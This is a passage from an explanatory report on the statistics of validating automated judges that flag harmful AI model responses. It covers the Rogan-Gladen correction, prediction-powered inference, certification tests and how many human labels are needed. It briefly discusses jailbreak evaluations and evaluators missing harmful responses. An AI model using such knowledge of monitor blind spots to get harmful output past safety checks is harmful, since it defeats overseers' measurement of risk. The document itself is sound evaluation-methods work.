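*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from a partly overlapping team, avoids this particular failure. The test repeatedly resamples the responses, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the evaluator's. It then compares chance-corrected agreement before and after the replacement. By default, the evaluator passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Perfect raters never disagree, so the allowed increase is zero and the evaluator that never flags anything would fail.

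The successor also doesn't require the same people to label every response. In simulations with four possible labels, it accepted 88% of models that were better than the human raters when it had 100 items, and 98% when it had 200. It wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of models that were worse. Yes-or-no labels require more items. The successor still needs three human labels per response, whereas most of FAR.AI's 600 responses had one.

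Both tests compare an evaluator with the available raters, so a pass means little if those raters are poor. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak raters to make a model look good, and recommend always reporting how well the raters agree with each other. But a pass can mislead even when agreement is high, because neither test can detect mistakes that the raters and the evaluator share.

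## How far does doubt about the evaluator widen the harm rate it reports?

An evaluator's misses lower its flag rate and its false positives raise it, so the flag rate can differ from the harm rate, the share of responses that are really harmful. In FAR.AI's random audit, both flags were false positives. Many teams still report the flag rate as the harm rate, with an interval that reflects only the number of responses tested.

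### Recovering the harm rate from the flag rate

Let s be the true harm rate, F the flag rate, m the evaluator's miss rate and f its false-positive rate. Flagged responses are either harmful ones that the evaluator caught, which make up s × (1 − m) of all responses, or harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, which make up (1 − s) × f. Therefore

F = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

Collecting the terms with s gives F − f = s × (1 − m − f), and so

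s = (F − f) / (1 − m − f)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for language models used as judges. They treat the human labels as the truth, so any mistakes in the labels carry over into the corrected rate.

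The flag rate equals the harm rate only when the false positives and misses cancel out, at a harm rate of s = f/(f + m). When the harm rate is lower than that, the flag rate is too high. Partial cancellation is common. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 misses, which together shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

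### A case that four false positives decide

Suppose an evaluator flags 300 of 10,000 responses, or 3%. In validation, it wrongly flagged 4 of 200 harmless responses (2%) and missed 5 of 50 harmful ones (10%). The corrected harm rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. If that is right, about 198 of the 300 flags are false. A Wilson interval for the flag rate alone runs from 2.7% to 3.4%, which excludes the corrected rate.

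The corrected rate depends heavily on the number of false positives, which was four. It would be 1.7% with three, 0.6% with five, and zero with six. If the true false-positive rate is 2%, a sample of 200 harmless responses will contain six or more false positives about 21% of the time. The number of misses hardly matters, since two to ten misses among the 50 harmful responses would leave the corrected rate between 1.1% and 1.3%.

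Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which explains the difference. With n responses tested, n₀ labelled harmless and n₁ labelled harmful, it is

[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + s² × m(1 − m)/n₁ ] / (1 − m − f)²

The first term is the sampling error in the flag rate. The second comes from estimating the false-positive rate on n₀ harmless responses, and the third from estimating the miss rate on n₁ harmful ones. Each error rate is weighted by the square of the share of responses it applies to. When 1.1% of responses are harmful, the weight is about 0.98 for the false-positive rate and 0.0001 for the miss rate. In this example, the false-positive rate accounts for about 97% of the variance and the flag rate for nearly all the rest. The standard error of the corrected rate is 1.1 percentage points, as large as the rate.

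The denominator contains the square of the gap between how often the evaluator flags harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a small gap makes the correction unstable and can widen the interval sharply. If an evaluator catches 30% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the gap is 20 percentage points, and the correction multiplies any error in the flag rate by five.

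Lee and colleagues calculate the interval with a method that Lang and Reiczigel developed for disease surveys. It adds about 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged responses to the test data, and one error and one correct verdict to each of the two labelled groups. It then recalculates the rate and its standard error, shifts the interval's centre slightly and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. Here the adjusted false-positive rate is 5/202, or 2.5%, and the adjusted miss rate is 6/52, or 11.5%. The interval is 0% to 3.1%.

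The next table shows how that interval changes when the team collects more data of one kind and observes the same rates:

| Data | 95% interval for the harm rate |
|---|---:|
| 10,000 tested, 200 harmless and 50 harmful labelled | 0% to 3.1% |
| 100,000 tested | 0% to 3.0% |
| 500 harmful labelled | 0% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 harmless labelled | 0% to 2.2% |
| 2,000 harmless labelled | 0.3% to 1.9% |

Running the evaluator on another 90,000 responses barely narrows the interval, but labelling 800 more harmless responses lowers the upper limit by almost a third. A total of 2,000 labelled harmless responses would be enough for the team to conclude that the model sometimes gives harmful help.

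The upper limit of 3.1% is probably somewhat high, because the method builds a symmetric interval before cutting it off at zero. The Wilson interval for 4 false positives in 200 is 0.8% to 5.0%. Using those limits in the correction, with the other rates unchanged, gives a harm rate between 0% and 2.5%.

### Dividing the labels between harmful and harmless responses

Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for splitting a fixed number of human labels between the two kinds of response. In the notation used here, the interval is shortest when

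n₀/n₁ ≈ [(1 − F)/F] × √(f/m)

The rule assumes that both error rates are small. For the worked example, it gives 32.3 × 0.447, or about 14 harmless responses for every harmful one, so 250 labels would cover 234 harmless responses and 16 harmful ones. The standard error would be 1.05 percentage points, compared with 1.13 for the original split of 200 and 50, and 1.42 for an equal split.

A team doesn't know f and m in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with, for example, ten responses of each kind. If the pilot found no false positives and one miss, the smoothed estimates would be 1/12 and 2/12, and under the rule the team would label 240 harmless responses and 10 harmful ones. A rough pilot is therefore good enough for dividing the labels, even though ten harmless responses are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate of 2% well. The team also can't know which responses are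 harmless before labelling them. But when harm is rare, a random sample is almost all harmless responses, which are the ones most needed for the correction.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 30%. They tried 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, with 1,000 tested responses, 200 labelled ones and 10,000 repetitions each. Intervals calculated from the flag rate alone almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where misses and false positives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, and the allocation rule made them shorter. Other simulations, with up to 500 labels and different error rates, had similar results. But none of the simulations used a false-positive rate below 10%, so they don't show how well the interval works when both harm and false positives are rare.

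Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels, split equally, would narrow the interval for this judge to less than 10 percentage points at a flag rate of 30%, with unlimited test data. Their own formula gives a number closer to 360.

On real data, the correction can make results worse if there are too few human labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the correct ranking, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the correct ranking in 86% of splits, but the correction added noise and lowered this to 46%. When 40% of the labels went to estimating the error rates, the correction instead raised the share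 of correct rankings from 61% to 75%.

### When the evaluator is not worth using

A team with 250 human labels could also ignore the evaluator and estimate the harm rate from a random sample of 250 responses. If the true rate is 1.1%, the standard error would be 0.67 percentage points. The corrected rate has a larger standard error, 1.13 points, even though it also uses 10,000 automated verdicts.

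Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate can beat human labels alone. If the evaluator's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and the harm rate must not be too far from 50%. On one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it. The condition is much stricter for rare harm. With a harm rate of 1.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the evaluator's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.8%.

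The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible, whenever the flag rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. In part of the recommendation audit, one error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that had made 3 false positives in 94 cases, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2%. A zero set this way does not show that the true rate is zero, so it must be reported with an interval. The study's interval accounted for uncertainty in both error rates by resampling them along with the data.

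If the evaluator flags nothing, the correction formula gives a harm rate of zero or less, whatever the miss rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions and flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### Certifying that harm is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the harm rate is below a limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It starts by assuming that the model is unsafe, with a harm rate of at least α, and certifies the model only if the flag rate would be surprisingly low under that assumption. A model with a harm rate of exactly α would have an expected flag rate of

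α′ = f + (1 − m − f) × α

The test then lowers this threshold to allow for sampling error:

threshold = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + α² × m(1 − m)/n₁ ]

The factor 1.645 is meant to limit the chance of certifying an unsafe model to 5%. The square root contains the same three sources of error as the variance of the corrected rate. With fewer human labels, the threshold falls, so the evaluator must flag the model less often for it to pass.

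In the worked example, the model's flag rate is 3%. It passes with a limit of 5%, which gives a threshold of 4.8%, but fails with a limit of 2%, which gives a threshold of 2.1%. If the team knew the evaluator's error rates exactly, the last two terms would be zero, the 2.1% threshold would rise to 3.4%, and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap", after an imaginary tester who knows the true error rates. Unlimited automated verdicts would not close the gap, because they shrink only the first term.

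A team can narrow the gap by assuming that the error rates fall within a range it already considers plausible. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, this helped most with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the true error rates lie outside that range, the test may certify unsafe models too often.

Feng and colleagues tried the test on three public datasets. On Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, two collections of online comments, they certified small language models that classified comments as toxic or hateful, with a larger model judging whether each classification was wrong. On SafeRLHF, they certified the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, using judges that included Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with fresh samples. The test kept the rate of false certifications near or below 5%. It certified acceptable models considerably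 more often than a test based on human labels alone when the judge was reliable, but it could do worse when the judge was poor. Both tests performed far worse than the oracle.

The 5% limit is less firm than the paper's promised finite-sample guarantee suggests. The theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate when the labelled set is tiny or failures are rare.

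They also give an example of a false certification with 25 human labels. The classifier was wrong on 41% of comments, well above the 30% limit. In the labelled sample, the judge flagged all eight of the classifier's errors but also nine of its 17 correct answers, an apparent false-positive rate of 53%. This raised the expected flag rate so much that the actual rate, 45%, looked low, and the classifier passed. It correctly failed a test that used only the 25 human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction would have exposed the problem, because a flag rate of 45% and a false-positive rate of 53% give a corrected error rate of −17%. A team should therefore calculate the corrected rate before accepting a certificate, and label more responses if it is clearly negative.

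### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate the evaluator's two error rates. The team has humans label a random sample of the tested responses and measures how far the evaluator's flag rate in that sample differs from the humans' harm rate. It then adds the difference to the flag rate for all responses:

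estimate = F + (H − F_L)

Here H is the share of the labelled responses that humans call harmful, and F_L is the share of the same responses that the evaluator flags. A later version, PPI++, gives the evaluator's verdicts a weight λ, chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

estimate = H + λ × (F − F_L)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts and a very large test set, the best λ is R − U, where R is the share of flagged responses that are harmful and U is the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. With that λ, the formula becomes F × R + (1 − F) × U, which weights R and U by the flag rate F, just as the correction for a sample balanced by verdict does.

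In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.33, because most flags are false. If the team draws its 250 human labels at random from the 10,000 responses, the large-sample formulas give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.04 |
| PPI | 0.92 |
| Human labels only | 0.67 |
| PPI++ | 0.56 |

Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the evaluator's error rates, and not as direct evidence of how common harm is. PPI++ uses them in both ways and is as precise as an estimate from about 350 human labels alone. In practice the advantage would be less certain, because a random sample of 250 would contain only about three harmful responses, too few to estimate λ well.

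GLIDE's *Case Study*, published with a software package for such estimates, tested PPI++ on R-Judge, a set of 568 records of AI agents' behaviour. Human experts had labelled 52.5% of the records unsafe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, flagged 65.5%. The case study used only 100 of the human labels at a time, repeating the test with 1,000 random selections. Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts were narrow but missed the experts' rate far too often, whereas the PPI intervals contained it about as often as they should. The best version also divided the records by type of application and was, on average, about as precise as an estimate from 157 human labels alone. Unsafe behaviour was common in this dataset, which makes the judge's verdicts more useful than they would be for rare harm.

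Feng and colleagues found that PPI usually recognised safe models more often than their own test did. They argue that estimating the two error rates is still worth some loss of power, because the rates show what is wrong with a judge and help a team choose a better one.

### Which method works when the data differ?

Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen for a different reason: it still works when harm is more common in the validation set than in the test data, as long as the evaluator's error rates are the same in both. In their simulations, they kept those error rates fixed and set the true rate of harm in the test data at 50%, while varying the rate in the validation set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but PPI did not.

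The bias can be large, as in the worked example. Humans call 50 of its 250 validation responses (20%) harmful, although only about 1.1% of the tested responses are. The evaluator flags 49 of the 250, so PPI adds 0.4 points to the flag rate and estimates a harm rate of 3.4%. Weighting by R and U gives an estimate of 5.2%.

But the simulation assumes that the evaluator's error rates stay the same, which is its most doubtful assumption in practice, because they can change with the model and the style of its responses. Suppose the false-positive rate is 2% in an old validation set but 3% on the new responses. With a true harm rate of 1.1%, the evaluator would flag about 4% of the new responses, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate based on the old rate would be 2.3%, about twice the true figure. PPI with fresh human labels would avoid this bias because the labels would reflect the evaluator's errors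 on the new responses.

The right method therefore depends on how the team chose the responses to label. Rogan-Gladen suits a set with fixed numbers of harmful and harmless responses, but not one balanced by the evaluator's verdict. On FAR.AI's 400 stratified responses, with an assumed flag rate of 10%, Rogan-Gladen would give a harm rate of about 8%, while weighting by R and U gives 35%. PPI requires a random sample of the tested responses, or one drawn with known probabilities that the team can use to reweight it. For a single model, a fresh random sample with PPI++ is the safest choice because it assumes nothing about the evaluator's past errors.

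For a leaderboard of many models, Rogan-Gladen is cheaper. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one validation can serve several models if the judge behaves the same way on all of them. In that case the comparison between models is also much more precise than either model's own harm rate, because the false-positive rate cancels out when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

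s₁ − s₂ = (F₁ − F₂) / (1 − m − f)

If the evaluator flags 3% of one model's 10,000 responses and 5% of another's, and its error rates are the same on both, the models' harm rates differ by about 2.3 points, plus or minus 0.7. But if its false-positive rate is 2% on the first model and 4% on the second, the corrected harm rates are 1.1% and 1.2%, and nearly all of the difference in flag rates comes from the extra false positives on the second model.

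## How many human labels are needed before a weakness can be claimed?

The number of labels a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. With about 60 harmful responses, a team can show that an evaluator misses roughly a fifth of them, but it may need several hundred to show that the evaluator does worse on chemistry than on cyber attacks. Kim (2026) observes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers seldom justify the size of their validation samples, and that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items humans should review.

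In *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also warns that there is no "one-size-fits-all formula". It says evaluators should define what they are measuring before they calculate its uncertainty.

### Estimating a rate to within a margin

Suppose a team wants to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence. Setting the margin of the normal interval, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), equal to d and solving for n gives

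n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n counts only the responses in the rate's denominator. For an overall disagreement rate near 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0004, or about 456 responses. For a miss rate near 20% and a margin of 10 points, n is about 62, and all 62 must be harmful. If 5% of responses are harmful, the team needs to label about 1,240 random responses to find them.

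Even then, about half of all samples of 1,240 will contain fewer than 62 harmful responses. To be 95% sure of finding enough, the team should plan to label about 1,500 responses. Alternatively, it can keep labelling random responses until it has found 62 harmful ones. This doesn't bias the miss rate, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on the evaluator's verdicts.

The formula needs a guess at the rate the team is trying to measure. If the miss rate turns out to be 30% instead of 20%, 62 harmful responses give a margin of about 11 points. A team with no idea of the rate can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample size, 97.

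A sample large enough to estimate overall agreement may contain too few harmful responses to estimate the miss rate. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found an extreme case of high agreement with a high miss rate when it used language models to look for faulty sentence pairs in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. A panel of language models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94.9% of pairs but found only 11% of the faulty ones. A single human judge agreed with the majority on only 86.9% of pairs but found 47% of the faulty ones.

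About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a sample of 456 would contain about 25 faulty pairs. If a validator missed 22 of the 25, the Wilson interval for its miss rate would be 70% to 96%, which is enough to show that it misses most faulty pairs. If it missed five, the interval would be 9% to 39%, which is too wide to tell a good validator from a poor one.

The required number also depends on whether the team wants to describe a fixed set of responses or to generalise beyond it. NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. If the team only wants the disagreement rate in one batch of 1,000 responses, 456 labels would cover nearly half the batch, so the sample size can be reduced to 456/(1 + 456/1,000), or about 313. But this smaller sample would not support a claim about next month's responses with the same margin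 of error.

### Ruling out a high error rate

Sometimes a team only wants to show that an error rate is below a limit. If it finds no errors, the rule of three gives the approximate number of responses, and solving the exact equation gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − limit)

The team needs 29 harmful responses with no misses to put a 95% upper confidence bound of 10% on the miss rate. It needs 59 for a bound of 5% and 299 for a bound of 1%. The same numbers of harmless responses with no false positives give the same bounds on the false-positive rate, and harmless responses are usually much easier to find.

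These numbers are enough only if no misses turn up, and even a good evaluator may well miss some. If the true miss rate is 5%, the evaluator will catch all 29 harmful responses only about 23% of the time, so a team trying to show that the rate is below 10% will usually fail. Allowing for one miss raises the required numbers to 46, 93 and 473. The team must choose this allowance in advance, because deciding to label more responses only after seeing a miss gives the evaluator a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

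### Power and the comparison of two categories

The *power* of a significance test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing the difference.

Suppose the evaluator misses 10% of harmful responses in one category and 20% in another, and the team labels n harmful responses in each. To have 80% power, it needs

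n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p̄ is their average. The result is about 199 harmful responses in each category.

With 199 in each, the observed rates have to differ by about 7.0 points to be significant. The true difference is 10 points, and sampling error gives the observed difference a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The 7.0-point threshold is therefore 0.84 standard deviations below the true difference, and the observed difference will exceed it in about 80% of samples. In the formula, 0.84 sets the power and 1.96 sets the significance level.

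If the team compares all ten pairs of five categories, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.81, so the team needs about 338 harmful responses in each category, or 1,690 in total. If 5% of responses are harmful, the team would have to label about 33,800 random responses to find that many.

After the review of disagreements, Timm and colleagues had between 42 and 60 harmful responses in each domain. With 50 in each of two domains, the power to detect a difference between miss rates of 10% and 20% is only about 29%, so the lack of a significant difference would be weak evidence that the rates are the same. A difference between 10% and 33%, close to the one FAR.AI observed between cyber and biology, would have about 80% power if the team had chosen that pair in advance. Correcting for comparisons between all ten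 pairs of domains lowers the power to about 50%.

A sample can be large enough to detect an overall difference without supporting claims about individual items. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared human-written names for concepts inside a language model with names from an automated pipeline. It estimated that about 20 fully rated concepts would give more than 99% power to detect the observed difference, but cautioned that this did not certify each concept in its library.

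That calculation used the difference the study observed, so it can't independently confirm that the sample was large enough. If a result has a p-value of exactly 0.05, this kind of calculation gives a power of about 50%, whatever the true difference is. A team planning a validation should instead base the calculation on the smallest difference that would change what the team does.

### When few errors are expected

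The formulas for margins and comparisons rely on the normal approximation, which can be badly wrong when the expected number of errors is small. Suppose a team will rewrite the evaluator's instructions if the miss rate in chemistry is shown to exceed 10%, and suspects that it is really 40%. The normal formula for comparing a rate with a fixed limit is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

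where p₀ is the limit and p₁ the suspected rate. It gives 12 harmful responses, in which an evaluator at the limit would miss only 1.2 on average.

Exact binomial probabilities show that 12 harmful responses are too few. If the miss rate were 10%, four or more misses would occur 2.6% of the time, just above the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows in this direction. The team must therefore require five misses, and an evaluator with a true miss rate of 40% will miss that many only 56% of the time. Raising that probability, the test's power, to 80% takes 16 harmful responses.

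If the suspected miss rate is 20%, the normal formula gives a sample of 86 harmful responses, but the exact test has 76% power at that size. With 87 responses, the power falls to 69%, because the required number of misses rises from 15 to 16. The exact test first reaches 80% power at about 94 responses. For the comparison between two categories, a standard correction that approximates Fisher's exact test raises the requirement from 199 to about 219 in each category. If all ten pairs are compared, the requirement rises from 338 to about 358 in each category.

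Margins need a similar check. For a false-positive rate near 1% and a margin of one point, the normal formula gives 381 harmless responses. Four false positives among them would produce a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.7%, so the upper limit would be well above the intended 2%. To plan for a particular upper limit L in a Wilson interval around an expected rate p, a team can use

n = 1.96² × L(1 − L) / (L − p)²

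For an expected rate of 1% and an upper limit of 2%, this gives 753 harmless responses, almost twice as many.

### The numbers together

The table below summarizes these results. For a miss rate, the "relevant" responses are those that humans label harmful. For a false-positive rate, they are those that humans label harmless, and for the overall disagreement rate, they are all responses. For the last column, we assume five relevant responses per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

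| Claim | Relevant responses | Random responses if 5% are harmful | Relevant responses if five share each prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disagreement rate near 5%, within 2 points | 456 | 456 | 1,004 |
| Miss rate near 20%, within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 | 137 |
| False-positive rate near 1%, upper limit 2% | 753 | 793 | 1,657 |
| Miss rate below 10%, no misses seen | 29 | 580 | 64 |
| Miss rate below 5%, no misses seen | 59 | 1,180 | 130 |
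| Miss rate below 1%, no misses seen | 299 | 5,980 | 658 |
| Miss rate above 10%, if it is really 20% | 94 | 1,880 | 207 |
| Miss rates of 10% and 20% differ, one planned pair | 199 per category | 3,980 per category | 438 per category |
| The same, comparing all pairs of five categories | 338 per category | 6,760 per category | 744 per category |

The numbers for two-category comparisons come from the normal approximation, so a team that will use Fisher's exact test needs 5% to 10% more labels. For the rows with no misses, the design effect is only a rough guide. Counting prompts instead of responses is safer, because if the evaluator misses nothing on 29 randomly chosen prompts, the 10% bound holds however strongly the responses to each prompt are correlated.

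The table doesn't apply directly if a team oversamples responses with high evaluator scores and reweights the results, because labels with unequal weights carry less information than the same number of equally weighted ones.

### Are 30, 50, 100 or 200 labels enough?

The usual rules of thumb look quite different depending on whether they count all responses or only harmful ones. The next table counts only harmful responses:

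| Harmful responses | Wilson interval if 20% are missed | 95% upper bound if none are missed | Power to tell 10% from 20%, with this many in each of two categories |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% to 37.3% | 9.5% | 19% |
| 50 | 11.2% to 33.0% | 5.8% | 29% |
| 100 | 13.3% to 28.9% | 3.0% | 51% |
| 200 | 15.0% to 26.1% | 1.5% | 80% |

Thirty harmful responses can rule out a miss rate of 10%, but only if the evaluator catches all of them. Fifty or 100 give a rough estimate of a single miss rate, and 200 in each category are enough for one planned comparison.

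If a rule refers to random responses, the numbers support much weaker claims. When 5% of responses are harmful, 21% of random samples of 30 contain no harmful responses. A sample of 200 contains about ten, and even if the evaluator misses none of them, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The same sample contains about 190 harmless responses, and if the evaluator flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 1.6%.

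Published minimums were usually set for narrower purposes. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and the paper makes no guarantees below that number. Even if an evaluator caught all 15 of 15 harmful responses, its true miss rate could still be 18%. Calderon and colleagues' minimum of 30 is for a t-test of whether an evaluator can replace a human rater. Husain and Shankar's 100 to 200 examples are for building and testing a detector for one failure type.

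Lee and colleagues give a condition that shows how low a minimum can be when the goal is modest. If an evaluator's two error rates are equal, they find that the Rogan-Gladen correction reduces the average bias of the reported harm rate once the number of human labels is roughly

2q / (2q − 1)²

where q is the share of verdicts that are correct. This is about three labels when q is 90% and 30 when q is 60%. But bias is only the average error over many repetitions. A single correction based on three labels could be wildly wrong, so the condition doesn't tell a team how many labels it needs for a useful estimate.

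*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to validate automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Where possible, it also advises them to use a power analysis to set the number of test items. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards, but the same calculations apply to both. NIST's request for comments on its draft practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, notes that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

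### Using the evaluator's verdicts to save labels

A team that wants the harm rate, rather than the evaluator's error rates, can combine a few human labels with many automated verdicts. Kim works out how many human labels this takes. Let n* be the number of labels the team would need without an evaluator, N the number of responses the evaluator has judged, and R² the squared correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human labels. Solving Kim's variance equation for the number of human labels gives

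n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

In Kim's example, R² is 0.70 and a study needs the precision that 200 human labels alone would give (n* = 200). With 2,000 automated verdicts, it needs only 65 human labels. Adding more verdicts helps less and less, because the study always needs at least n* × (1 − R²) human labels, which is 60 here.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* uses the same relationship and suggests that an evaluator is worth using when its R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. R² is about 0.68 for the invented evaluator with six disagreements in 200 responses. It is about 0.30 for the evaluator that flagged 3% of responses when only about 1.1% were harmful, even though that evaluator's error rates were 2% and 10%. At that R², even an unlimited number of automated verdicts could replace at most 30% of the human labels.

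Kim's formula requires an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot suggests 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, the 65 human labels and 2,000 verdicts will be as precise as about 126 human labels alone, instead of 200. The estimate of R² is especially uncertain when the pilot contains only a few harmful responses.

Kim also shows how to divide the human labels when the evaluator predicts them better for some kinds of response than for others. In one example, R² is 0.8 in one group of 500 items and 0.3 in another. The best division needs 94 human labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. For the same precision, sampling both groups at the same rate needs about 101, and a poor division, with 150 from the first and 45 from the second, needs 195. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding a bad division. Among the cases Kim tried, the best division needed at most 12.9%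 fewer labels than equal rates.

Using automated verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate how many responses are harmful, but not the number needed to estimate the miss rate, because only human labels can show which harmful responses the evaluator missed.

### Exploring first and testing later

Few teams can afford 33,800 labels to search five categories for a weakness. It is cheaper to form hypotheses from a small sample and then label a fresh sample large enough to test the most important ones.

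In the exploratory stage, the team labels perhaps 100 to 200 responses, calculates the evaluator's error rates and reads the disagreements. Suppose the invented evaluator missed three of the four harmful chemical responses. This result isn't statistically significant after correction for five categories, so the team can't yet claim a weakness, but it has reason to investigate chemistry.

Before collecting the new sample, the team writes down:

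- the category or failure type to be tested, with its definition;
- the miss rate that would lead the team to change the evaluator;
- the number of responses, the test and the number of misses that will count as evidence.

If a miss rate above 10% is unacceptable and the team wants 80% power to detect a rate of 20%, it needs about 94 fresh harmful chemical responses. It will claim a weakness if the evaluator misses at least 16 of them. Comparing chemistry with cyber would take 199 responses in each category, or 398 in total. Comparing all pairs of five categories would have taken 1,690. The exploratory responses don't count towards the new total.

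The main drawback is that a small exploratory sample may point to the wrong category. Suppose the evaluator misses 20% of harmful responses in one category and 10% in each of the other four, and the exploratory sample has 20 harmful responses from each category. The weak category will have the highest observed miss rate only about 59% of the time, if ties are broken at random. Testing the two categories with the highest observed miss rates raises the chance of including the weak one to about 79%, but roughly doubles the number of labels needed in the second stage. If misses in one category would do far more damage than misses in the others, the team should test that category whatever the exploratory sample shows.

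NAAIMES recommends a similar separation for teams that tune prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities. It suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for a final test, with no overlap. It calls reusing the tuning data for final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. But it treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items usually matters more.

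*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* finds that systems for building automated evaluators rarely separate the data used to adjust an evaluator from the data used to validate it.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Waiting for a conclusive result can cause harm. Suppose the evaluator screens 1,000 chemical responses a day, of which 50 are harmful, and it misses 20% of those instead of an acceptable 10%. Finding 94 harmful responses by random sampling takes about 1,880 labels, or 19 days at 100 labels a day. In that time, the evaluator lets through about 95 more harmful responses than it would at the acceptable rate.

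To decide whether to act sooner, a team can compare the cost of acting with the expected cost of waiting. If q is the probability that the weakness is real, L the loss from leaving a real weakness in place, and A the cost of acting, it should act when

q × L > A

This assumes that the action would prevent the whole loss.

A few responses can considerably raise q, the chance that the miss rate exceeds 20%. Suppose the team gives each category a prior equivalent to having seen two misses in 20 harmful responses, which puts q at 8%. Three misses in the next four harmful responses would raise q to about 50%, and the team should then act if the loss from ignoring a real weakness would be more than twice the cost of acting. With a uniform prior, the same four responses would put q at 99%, so the team should check whether a more sceptical prior would change its decision.

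The action can be temporary and take fairly little effort. The team might have humans read chemical responses that scored just below the evaluator's threshold, which also produces more labels, or lower the threshold for chemistry until the second sample is ready. But reacting often to chance patterns causes problems too. A lower threshold produces more false positives, and rewriting the instructions to fix an imaginary weakness in one category may create a real one in another.

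Timm and colleagues make a related argument about their jailbreak results. They acknowledge that their evaluator misses a substantial share of harmful responses, but argue that finding any universal jailbreak in a severe domain is reason to improve a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on at least three quarters of a domain's requests. The evaluator's misses can only hide such jailbreaks. Its false positives are unlikely to make a jailbreak look universal, because even at a rate of 16.5%, the top of the interval for chemistry, they would affect about one request in six. The argument would fail only if a particular jailbreak style made the evaluator wrongly flag most responses, which the team could check by having humans read some of the flagged ones.

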